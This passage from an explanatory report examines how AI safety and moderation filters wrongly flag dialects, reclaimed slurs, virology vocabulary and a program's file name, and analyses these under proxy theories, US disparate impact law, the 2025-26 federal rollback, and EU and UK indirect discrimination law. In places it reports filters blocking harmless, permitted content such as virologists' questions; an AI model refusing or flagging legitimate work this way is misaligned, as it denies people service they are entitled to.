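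This test doesn't require anyone to identify the feature responsible, which is hard in a model that combines hundreds of them. But a ceiling designed for hiring would miss almost any disparity in a safety filter that rarely flags anything. In the earlier example of a million messages, the filter wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless messages in a dialect and 1 percent of those in Standard English. If the dialect's speakers were exactly the members of one protected group, the mutual information between group and flag would be only about 0.0015 bits.

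Even if all 12,938 of the filter's flags fell on that group, the figure would rise only to 0.044 bits, or 9.4 percent after adjusting for group size, and the filter would pass under both ceilings. This is because most people in every group are never flagged, and the absence of a flag reveals very little about them.

Swisher offers the ceilings as illustrations for decisions such as hiring, housing and credit, and expects agencies to adjust them. A much lower ceiling could catch a biased filter. But the test also counts correct flags, so it could catch an accurate filter too if one group posted more harmful content.

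### Why examples can't settle the question

Hellman thinks the statistical, historical and intentional accounts each describe a way people use the word "proxy", and she doesn't choose among them. In her view, people want to know whether the law or morality should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on S. The answer depends on two further questions.

Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends partly on what discrimination is. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects racial prejudice but unconsciously rates a Black candidate lower than a white one. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused the decision, but not if it depends on his own reasons for acting. A filter has no reasons of its own, so if discrimination depends on reasons, a filter uses a proxy only if a person told it to, and only the intentional account is possible. If discrimination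 depends on causes, all three accounts remain possible.

The other question is why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman believes that race and sex are protected because treating people differently because of them is especially likely to demean them, so she counts P as a proxy if using it sends a similar message. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, sends much the same message as marking down women, but preferring students whose parents didn't go to college is unlike preferring students by race. Zip codes are a closer case, because many people know the history of lending by neighborhood. Someone who thinks discrimination law is mainly meant to undo past injustice would have more reason to prefer Johnson's account.

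The courts haven't given developers a consistent answer. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* compares three US cases:

- In *Rice v. Cayetano*, Hawaii limited voting for a state agency to descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778. The Supreme Court called ancestry a proxy for race, although some white residents qualified and some nonwhite residents didn't.
- In *Williams v. Dart*, a Chicago-area sheriff refused to release defendants who had been granted bail. An appeals court accepted neighborhood and arrest history as plausible proxies for race, but was unwilling to say the same of pending charges, which are also linked to race.
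- In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, a company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who wouldn't cut off her locks. The court accepted that the hairstyle was associated with race but ruled against her because a hairstyle isn't immutable.

Gamal argues that the judges presented value judgments as obvious facts, and that programmers now do the same with less scrutiny. A programmer may delete zip codes from a model but keep other features that are just as closely tied to race, without having to explain why. The formal tests support Gamal's argument, because someone must decide how much is too much when setting Datta's minimums, Sharma's B and Swisher's ceiling. A filter developer makes a similar choice when deciding which dialects and identity words to test.

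### Four features, seven tests

The theories were developed mostly for fields such as lending, insurance and hiring. The table applies them to four features that automated checks have penalized. S is race for AAE grammar, and membership in the targeted group for a reclaimed slur.

| Test | AAE grammar | Reclaimed slur | Virology vocabulary | Program's file name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation | Yes | Depends who uses the word | Possibly, if weak links count | Possibly, if weak links count |
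| Prince and Schwarcz | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Johnson | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| *Feeney* | Only if chosen to target Black users | Only if chosen to target the group | No | No |
| Datta and colleagues | Depends on the minimums | Depends who uses the word | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Swisher (whole filter) | Unlikely if flags are rare | Unlikely if flags are rare | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
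| Hellman | Plausibly | Arguable | No | No |

Prince and Schwarcz's test is designed to catch accurate discrimination, so it can miss a filter that wrongly flags African American English (AAE). The test concerns why a feature is a useful predictor. If AAE speakers don't post more harmful content than other people, AAE doesn't predict harm, and the test doesn't apply. AAE does predict raters' "offensive" labels, but it probably wouldn't count as a proxy for race there either. Sap and colleagues' raters became more lenient when they considered the author's race, so they seem to have objected to the wording. AAE would then probably still predict their labels among Black authors alone, which would mean that its predictive value doesn't depend on its correlation with race.

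Johnson's account gives the opposite result if segregation helped keep AAE distinct and prejudice against its speakers shaped the labels. Both seem likely, but it would be hard to show that they explain a particular filter's scores. Under *Feeney*, even an operator that learned of the disparity from an audit and kept the filter could say that it acted in spite of the effect on Black users.

The theories disagree even more sharply about whether a reclaimed slur is a proxy. Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged texts with slurs harmful far less often when the author belonged to the targeted group, so the word can't be predicting harm by revealing membership. It is therefore not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's theory, but it clearly is under Johnson's, because hostility toward the group made the word a slur.

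Correlation can be misleading when a filter flags a slur that its targets also use for themselves. If outsiders often use the word as an insult, its use may have little correlation with group membership overall, even though nearly all the wrongful flags fall on members. An auditor would see the link only by looking at harmless posts separately. Hellman's test of whether a rule demeans people also gives no clear answer, because blocking the slur can express respect for the people it targets but can also demean them by treating their own name for themselves as abuse.

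Virology vocabulary and the file name "HERMES.md" aren't proxies for a protected trait under any of the main theories. The loosest definition could include both, because virologists and programmers may differ from the general population in sex or national origin. This is a good reason not to use that definition. The answer could change if an operator blocked a program because people of one nationality used it.

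Penalizing these features can still be unfair. Virologists whose questions a filter blocks, and programmers like sasha-id, can complain that the evidence is weak, the consequences are excessive and the means of appeal are poor. Their complaints would be just as strong if they all belonged to the majority.

### Whether a dialect is part of race

All these theories assume that a proxy and the trait it stands for are different things. Some scholars deny this for race. Hellman describes the philosopher Lily Hu's view that some features that machine learning finds correlated with being Black are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. Gamal makes a related historical argument. American courts once decided people's race by features such as hair texture, and census takers classified some people of mixed Native American descent by the community they lived in. Calling such features proxies implies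 that race existed separately from them, but officials used them to define it.

Neither argument is about AAE, but both could extend to it. Many Black people don't speak AAE, but that isn't a decisive objection, because a feature can help define a social group without every member having it. A better reason for caution is that Black people speak many varieties of English, and NSFW-T penalized AAE but not Jamaican English. Calling this a penalty on being Black would hide that difference, which matters to the people affected.

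US courts would probably be reluctant to treat a dialect as part of race. *Protecting Protected Characteristics* (2024) notes that narrow readings of "race" have allowed employers to discriminate lawfully over hairstyles associated with race. People learn a dialect and can often switch to another, so a court that requires an immutable trait could treat dialect like a hairstyle.

Hellman thinks it often makes no practical difference whether a feature is a proxy for a protected trait or part of it. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, for example, the distinction doesn't matter as long as the law treats both the same way. But it would matter for African American English (AAE) under the intentional test. If AAE is only a possible proxy for race, someone challenging a rule against its grammar has to show that the operator chose the rule because it would affect Black users. They wouldn't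 have to show this if AAE is part of race, because an operator who knowingly wrote such a rule has already acted on race.

The second view could also make the problem harder to fix. Gamal explains that under the "colorblind" approach in US law, decisions based on race are suspect even when they are meant to repair discrimination. An operator that added AAE examples to its training data to reduce wrongful flags might then have to justify doing so.

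## US disparate impact law and why it seldom reaches safety filters

US disparate impact law concerns the effect of a neutral practice on a protected group, so an operator can break it without meaning to discriminate. A person who sues under it doesn't need to prove that a dialect is a proxy for race. The law mainly covers jobs, housing and credit, while most people whom safety filters wrongly flag are using a social network or a chatbot. It therefore seldom reaches these filters, even though its focus on effects seems to suit systems that have no intentions. Federal agencies have also been abandoning the doctrine since April 2025.

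### From Griggs to the three-step test

Disparate impact doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

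In 1989 the Court made these cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. The Court held that this imbalance proved nothing by itself, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. They also had to persuade a judge that the company's business reasons were inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress shifted the burden of proving business reasons to employers but kept the first holding.

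The 1991 act also wrote the test into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
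3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

If a worker can't separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, the worker can challenge the whole process under the act. This could help against a filter that combines hundreds of features.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required "robust causality", so that defendants wouldn't be held liable for racial disparities they didn't create. The Court worried that companies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

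### A workplace filter under the test

Suppose an employer runs a safety filter on its internal chat to catch harassment. The filter flags 1 percent of harmless messages from white employees and 3 percent of those from Black employees, because some Black employees write in African American English (AAE). Each flag goes on the sender's record, which managers consult when deciding on promotions. The record matters legally because a flag that no manager saw would hardly affect anyone's job.

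The Black employees must first show a disparity large enough to count. A common yardstick is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with other agencies in 1978. The rule compares the share of each group that passes. If one group's pass rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of disparate impact. For this filter the calculation is

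97% / 99% = 98%

The filter easily satisfies the rule, although it is three times as likely to flag a harmless message from a Black employee. The rule works better for hiring tests that many people fail. When nearly everything passes, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails several times as often as the other. This filter could flag 20 percent of Black employees' harmless messages and still satisfy the rule.

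The answer can change if the employees count people instead of messages. The table assumes that everyone sends 100 harmless messages and that each message has an independent chance of being wrongly flagged.

| What counts as passing | White employees | Black employees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless message gets through | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98% |
| Fewer than five flags in 100 messages | 99.7% | 81.8% | 82% |
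| No flags in 100 messages | 36.6% | 4.8% | 13% |

An employer would fail the rule badly if it denied promotion after a single flag, but would just satisfy it if it waited for five flags, despite a roughly fiftyfold difference in risk.

Under the guidelines, a gap small enough to pass the four-fifths rule can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice. In 1,000 harmless messages from each group, the filter would wrongly flag about 10 from white employees and 30 from Black employees. If the flags were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. But the same people tend to be flagged repeatedly, so an expert witness would need to allow for that.

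An audit of dialect alone wouldn't give the employees these numbers. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged 3 percent of messages in AAE and 1 percent of all others, and Black employees wrote half of their messages in AAE. The filter would then wrongly flag 2 percent of their messages, and a court would consider a disparity half as large as the one between dialects.

The employees would next have to prove causation. They would name the filter as the practice they were challenging, since a complaint about promotions in general would repeat the mistake in *Wards Cove*. The employer might reply that Black employees' messages differ in some other way, perhaps because more of these employees work in a department that handles complaints. The employees could answer by rewriting the same messages in Standard English and running both versions through the filter, as Kim and colleagues did with image prompts.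 They would need access to the filter to do this, but causation is still easier to prove for a filter than for an interview, because nobody can repeat an interview with only the candidate's dialect changed.

At the second step, the employer would say that it has to stop harassment, which is a legitimate aim. It would have more trouble showing that this filter serves that aim. If harassment is rare, most flags will be wrong, and a record full of wrong flags is poor evidence about who deserves promotion. The employer would have a better defense if a person checked each flag before it went on the record.

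The employees could still win at the third step by pointing to a better filter. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a few dozen dialect examples removed nearly all of the gap without reducing accuracy. If a retrained filter worked as well on the employer's chat and cost about the same, an employer that refused to use it would lose, even if the original filter had caught real harassment.

### Users of platforms and chatbots

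The same filter on Instagram would raise no claim under Title VII, because Instagram's users aren't its employees. Housing and credit laws would apply only in unusual cases, such as when a landlord's chatbot blocked applicants who wrote in a dialect. The federal law on public accommodations, meaning businesses open to the public, was written for places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, which includes most school districts that filter students' messages. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Students therefore couldn't sue to enforce agencies' rules against disparate impact and depended on the agencies to enforce them.

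Section 1981, a federal law that guarantees people of every race an equal right to make contracts, can apply to a platform's terms of service, but it requires proof of intent. A Black user would have to show that the company meant to treat Black users worse, not just that its classifier learned a mistaken association from its training data.

Companies have two further protections even if a user finds a suitable law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from many lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith decisions to remove material. It is less clear how it applies when a company's chatbot refuses to answer a question. The First Amendment also protects a platform's editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way Facebook and YouTube select posts for their main feeds as expressive activity. Justice Amy Coney Barrett,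 who agreed with the decision, wondered whether the answer would be the same if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what that meant. Safety filters work in much the same way, but the Court didn't resolve the question.

Some states' public accommodation laws go further than federal law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers online businesses and lists more traits than Title VII, including sexual orientation and primary language. A user could argue that a dialect counts as a primary language, though a court might well disagree. The larger obstacle is that the act generally requires intentional discrimination, with an exception for violations of federal disability law.

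New Jersey and the District of Columbia offer users a better starting point because they accept disparate impact claims against public accommodations. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules for these claims in December 2025. How far either law covers a social network's moderation is largely untested, and a platform could still invoke Section 230, which overrides conflicting state law. New York law is less certain. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, cite an October 2025 ruling in which the state's highest court left open whether unequal educational outcomes alone could support a claim under New York's human rights law.

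### Newman v. Google

The best-known lawsuit over racial bias in moderation began in June 2020, when a group of African American and Hispanic video makers alleged that YouTube, which Google owns, restricted their videos, removed them or stopped them from earning money because of the creators' race. They sued under Section 1981, the First Amendment, the Unruh Act and several other laws.

Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the case in June 2021. The First Amendment claim failed because YouTube isn't part of the government. On the Section 1981 claim, she found that the plaintiffs had offered only their own belief that race explained YouTube's decisions. According to Eric Goldman's *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation*, she also held against them the fact that many of their videos were still available and able to earn money. That reasoning suits a claim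 that YouTube deliberately targeted Black creators, but it would be a poor answer to a disparate impact claim, because a filter can leave up 97 percent of a group's harmless videos and still remove a much larger share of them than it does for other groups.

The plaintiffs tried again, relying on a promise YouTube had added to its rules in late 2021 to apply them "to everyone equally", whatever a creator's background. By 2023 the case was mainly about whether YouTube had broken this promise, and a different judge, Vince Chhabria, was hearing it. In *Newman v. Google LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2023), he held that the promise was definite enough to enforce. He also found it plausible in general that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race. But he dismissed the case for good, because the plaintiffs' evidence didn't suggest that the algorithm had discriminated against them, and they had already had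 six chances to make their case.

The plaintiffs' main evidence was a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos by supposedly white users. Twenty-six of the 58 came from large corporations, which the plaintiffs counted as white without a good reason. Many of the paired videos had little in common. One pair matched a video accusing YouTube of sabotage with a tutorial on contacting its support team. Another matched two tutorials on Donald Trump's makeup with one by a plaintiff who joked about the Ku Klux Klan and "white supremacy" colors. The judge thought the jokes were probably meant to mock racists, but said they would readily explain the restriction. That explanation rules out race as the reason but doesn't show that the filter was right, since Twitter's researchers found that the company's model penalized this kind of counterspeech too heavily.

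In a few closer comparisons, YouTube had restricted one plaintiff's boxing videos and another's gory Halloween makeup tutorial, but not similar videos by white users. Chhabria wanted to know how YouTube had treated the plaintiffs' and white users' other videos. If it had also restricted some of the white users' gory tutorials and left some of the plaintiff's unrestricted, the difference would show only that the algorithm "does not always get it right". YouTube's promise of equal treatment did not guarantee a perfect algorithm. The closest examples also predated this promise.

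The judge gave little weight to statements that Google staff had allegedly made in 2017 about filtering by identity. The complaint was vague about what they had said, and he noted that "in machine-learning years, four years is an eternity". His point about time makes sense for any one version of a filter, but it also means that an audit can lose much of its legal value by the time a case reaches a judge.

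How the plaintiffs selected videos was a more basic flaw in the chart than its size. They picked their own videos because YouTube had restricted them and the comparison videos because it hadn't, so the chart couldn't show how often YouTube restricted either group's videos. A sound comparison would start with random samples of harmless videos from each group. It would need roughly 770 videos per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between wrongful flag rates of 1 and 3 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would also require knowing the creators' race, which platforms generally don't record.

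Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases, approves of high barriers to them. In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, he argues that a service of YouTube's size will make millions of mistakes even if it is very accurate, and that any group could hire a statistician to find some difference in how the service treats that group's posts. But he wonders what evidence would ever satisfy the court. He earlier argued that nobody can prove bias because there is no baseline for unbiased moderation, and that a service can't be biased against everyone.

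The second point is true but doesn't help a service that is biased against some people. The first is too strong, because an auditor can rewrite a harmless post in another dialect and use the original's score as the baseline. Such a test wouldn't have proved the *Newman* plaintiffs' claim about race, but it would have given the judge a reason to let the case continue to the stage where they could ask for YouTube's data.

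### The Gmail spam suit

The Republican National Committee (RNC), which raises much of the party's money by email, sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to users' spam folders for a short period each month from February to September of that year. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (Eastern District of California, 2023), the judge quotes the RNC's charge that Google was trying to "secretly suppress" a major party's speech and income.

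The RNC relied partly on a 2022 study by researchers at North Carolina State University, who signed up for emails from candidates in the 2020 election. They found that Gmail marked Republican emails as spam more often than Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo marked more Democratic emails as spam. The study didn't cover the RNC's own emails, and the researchers objected to the way Republicans used it. Eric Goldman (2026) suggests in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* that Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam. If so, the gap in flag rates doesn't measure how many wanted emails were flagged.

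The RNC also ran its own test, sending two groups of users different versions of an email, each connected with a different variant of its donation page, according to court findings quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, while almost all copies of the other went to spam. The test was a good way to find a technical trigger, much like sasha-id's search for "HERMES.md". But the result undermined the claim of political bias, and the RNC conceded that it suggested Google wasn't filtering emails by their content.

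As evidence, the RNC said that the problem stopped once it sued, although it was sending more emails than before, and that Google's own data showed its spam rate was within the suggested limits. The trial judge rejected Google's Section 230 defense, which Goldman thinks was wrong, but still dismissed the case because the RNC's claims didn't meet the requirements of the laws it had invoked.

A federal appeals court agreed in January 2026. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that the RNC couldn't sue under the Unruh Act because it was neither a Gmail user nor trying to become one. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* reports that the RNC had argued the act forbids discrimination by political affiliation, a question the court didn't need to decide. The court also declined to treat Google as a common carrier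 that, like a railroad, must serve everyone, and it rejected a negligence claim partly because liability might discourage useful spam filtering.

The Gmail ruling isn't binding precedent, but its reasoning about standing could matter for safety filters. If a site uses another company's moderation service, someone whose post the service wrongly flags may never have visited that company's website, agreed to its terms or tried to become its customer. A court that followed the ruling could find that this person has no Unruh Act claim against the moderation company.

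TechFreedom, a group that supported Google in the appeal, argued that courts aren't equipped to second-guess filters that work with changing probabilities. But judges examine statistical selection methods in employment cases, so complexity alone is a weak reason to keep filters out of court. The RNC's theory of harm was its weaker point, because the RNC had evidence of misdirected emails but little evidence that politics was the reason.

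### The federal rollback

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The order couldn't repeal Title VII, but it could change what agencies investigate and which regulations they keep.

The Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. It argued that the regulations forbade conduct that the statute allows, a tension the Supreme Court had noted in *Sandoval*. The department said it would no longer pursue recipients of federal money for unintended effects. It skipped the usual public comment period, so the change took effect at once.

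Other agencies followed in 2026. HR Law Watch reports that the Department of Transportation changed its Title VI rules in June and the Department of Labor did so at the start of July. The Education Department issued its own rescission on July 23 (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). This change was probably the most important for a student whose school's filter misreads a dialect, because after *Sandoval* the student could not bring such a claim in court. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

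The most ambitious step was a June 9, 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for effects alone. It said that disparate impact should serve only to uncover practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. It then reinterpreted each step of the test, which would considerably change the case of the imagined workplace filter.

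| Question | Employees' position under the traditional test | Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the filter cause the gap? | They must show that it did | They must give specific evidence from the start of the case |
| Does the business need it? | The employer must justify it with evidence | It is enough that the filter is rational or helpful |
| Is there a better filter? | They can win if the employer refuses an effective alternative | They lose if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

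An employer could nearly always meet the second requirement, because even an inaccurate filter may help catch some harassment. The third gives employees a better chance than it seems to. The office reasons that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks suggests that an employer wanted the disparity. If employees showed their employer a retrained filter that was just as cheap and effective, and the employer kept the old one, the employees might win even under the office's reading, though they would need unusually clear evidence.

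In October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review, the agency scheduled the final decision for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management had already dropped the guidelines from its own regulations in July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

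Courts and experts could keep using the four-fifths rule even if the guidelines were withdrawn. Losing the rule would matter little for filters anyway, because it misses gaps like the one between flag rates of 1 and 3 percent.

### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

None of these steps repealed the 1991 act. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion can guide agencies but doesn't bind courts, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. The National Women's Law Center warns in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias. An employer that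 stops testing may avoid recording racial comparisons, but it could miss a faulty filter that employees later sue over.

States and cities can enforce their own laws whatever federal agencies decide, as former Democratic officials from the EEOC and the Labor Department pointed out soon after Trump's order (HR Dive, 2026). A state agency has an advantage over a single user because it can investigate before it sues. It could ask a company for error rates that the *Newman* plaintiffs had no way to obtain.

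Unequal effects can also help prove intent. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court said that judges could consider a policy's effects together with its history, the events that led to it and any departure from normal procedure. Hartz and colleagues expect the Justice Department to use statistics in this way under Title VI. A plaintiff might point to an internal study that managers ignored, as NBC's sources said happened at Instagram. But the study alone wouldn't be enough, because *Feeney* requires proof that the disparity was intentional, not just that managers knew about it.

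Users can also sue under contract law. Judge Chhabria thought that YouTube's promise of equal treatment was enforceable, so a platform can take on a duty that discrimination law doesn't impose. It can also drop that duty by changing its terms, and Goldman publicly urged YouTube to delete the promise.

### The dispute over the doctrine

Opponents of disparate impact argue first from the text of the law. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, which the Office of Legal Counsel reads as a ban on unequal treatment, not unequal results. This argument is stronger for Title VI, which has no language about effects, than for Title VII, to which Congress added the disparate impact test in 1991. The office concedes that Congress accepted *Griggs*, so it relies mainly on the Constitution to challenge the current reading of Title VII.

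The office's constitutional argument is that the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions by race. The leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and that the Uniform Guidelines require up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single study of whether a test works.

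Defenders reply that the law punishes only unjustified practices. An employer whose test produces a large disparity can still win by showing that the test predicts good work. NWLC also argues that removing a bad test helps people in every group. For example, white applicants with old student debts benefit too when an employer stops checking credit histories for jobs that have nothing to do with money. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, extends the defense to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), writing that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A law that requires proof of motive therefore works poorly for such systems.

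Civil rights lawyers also worry about effects outside court. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund told Walsh and Sawchuk that schools used to write their policies with the disparate impact rules in mind, even when enforcement was weak. If he is right, a school buying a filter now has less reason to ask the supplier about the filter's error rates for different groups.

The problem in *Ricci* is much less serious for a safety filter. New Haven had a limited number of promotions, so promoting one firefighter meant passing over another. An operator that retrains its filter to stop flagging harmless AAE takes nothing from people who write in Standard English, as long as the filter doesn't make more errors on their messages. Setting a more lenient threshold for Black users would be different, because the operator would be treating the same message differently depending on the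 sender's race.

Even retraining may carry legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel says neutral measures count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change a racial balance. An operator could answer that its purpose was to correct mistakes, and it would have a good argument if it fixed errors wherever it found them.

A pending Supreme Court case could affect how much such challengers have to prove. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that in October the Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A parents' group says the county designed its neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students weren't underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. The justices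 will consider whether people who challenge a neutral policy as intentional discrimination must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could affect employment law. If the parents win on broad grounds, someone might be able to challenge an employer's retrained filter without showing that it made more mistakes on their own group's messages.

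## European and UK law: indirect discrimination and platform duties

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, in services offered to the public as well as in jobs. If a filter removes someone's harmless post, that person therefore has a better starting point for a legal claim in Paris or London than in most of the United States. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and hear appeals.

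### The test for indirect discrimination

Directive 2000/43, the EU's main law on race discrimination, sets out a test with four steps:

1. An operator uses an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice.
2. It puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. The operator has a legitimate aim.
4. The means are appropriate and necessary for that aim.

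The person complaining has to establish facts that suggest discrimination. The operator must then prove that it didn't discriminate, for instance by justifying the practice.

The test under the UK's Equality Act 2010 is much the same, although its last step is to decide whether the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court made such cases easier to bring. The Home Office required staff to pass a test before they could apply for promotion. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, and nobody knew why. The court ruled that the staff didn't have to explain why. Someone challenging a filter would likewise not have to work out which words or features had raised its scores.

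### Which traits and services the law covers

EU directives protect fewer traits in services than in employment, while the UK act protects most of the same traits in both.

| Trait | EU directives on services | UK Equality Act on services |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes, except in media content and advertising | Yes |
| Religion or belief | No | Yes |
| Disability | No | Yes |
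| Sexual orientation | No | Yes |
| Age | No | Adults only |
| Language, dialect or occupation | Not in themselves | Not in themselves |

If a filter removes a slur that a gay man has reclaimed, he could therefore bring a discrimination claim based on his sexual orientation in the UK, but not under the EU directives. EU countries can go further than the directives, and Germany protects religion, disability, age and sexual identity in many standard consumer contracts.

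Both sets of rules can apply online. The UK act covers services to the public whether or not users pay. The EU's race directive doesn't define a service, but a service in EU law is usually something provided for payment. The EU's top court has accepted in another context that the payment can come from advertisers, so a free social network probably qualifies. A paid chatbot almost certainly does. Sex discrimination in moderation is harder to challenge, because a platform could argue that its feed is media content.

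### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

The closest precedent for a filter that penalizes a proxy is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. In 1999 and 2000, the power company CHEZ put all customers' electricity meters in the district on pylons, six or seven meters above the ground. In other districts, it put them 1.7 meters above the ground, usually on the customer's property.

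CHEZ said it wanted to stop people from tampering with meters and making illegal connections. Nikolova thought the company was overcharging her, but she couldn't read her meter to check. Customers could ask CHEZ to send staff in a truck with a lifting platform to read the meter, or pay for a second meter at home.

EU Law Analysis (2015), a legal blog, reports that the judges asked CHEZ's lawyer whether its engineers knew individual customers' payment records when they decided where to put meters. The lawyer replied that the engineers looked at the district's situation, and that customers couldn't appeal. A filter does something similar when it raises a message's score because other people who write the same way have posted abuse.

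Nikolova told the Court that she wasn't Roma. The Court ruled that she could still complain of discrimination, because a measure that she said CHEZ had based on her neighbors' Roma ethnicity put her at the same disadvantage as them. The UK added a similar rule to the Equality Act in 2024. A white user who writes in a dialect associated with an ethnic minority might therefore be able to challenge a filter that penalizes that dialect.

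The Court then explained how a Bulgarian judge should decide whether this was direct discrimination, meaning that CHEZ had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin. Several facts pointed that way:

- CHEZ used the practice only in districts known to be mostly Roma.
- In other cases it had said that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering.
- It offered no evidence of the tampering, which it called common knowledge.
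- It treated everyone in the district as a potential offender, whatever they had done.

If the judge found these facts sufficient to presume discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

Even if CHEZ succeeded, the practice would still meet the first two steps of the test for indirect discrimination. Tampering in a district is a neutral criterion, but CHEZ's use of it affected Roma people in much greater proportions. The Court rejected the idea that only serious or obvious inequality counts. CHEZ had also wanted to compare Nikolova's district only with districts that had similar levels of tampering, according to a later post by her lawyer on EU Law Analysis (2015). The Court instead treated all the company's customers in a town as comparable.

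The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims, and that raising the meters would probably help. But CHEZ had to prove how much tampering there had been and why a major risk remained many years later. The judge also had to consider less restrictive methods. Bulgaria's equality commission said other power companies had returned their meters to a normal height and used other methods to prevent tampering.

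Even if no other measure worked as well, the judge would still have to weigh the harm. The practice stigmatized a whole district and kept people from checking their bills, though most of them had done nothing wrong. It seemed impossible to justify to the Court, which left the final decision to the judge in Sofia. According to the Open Society Foundations, CHEZ agreed to move the meters, so the judge never made that decision.

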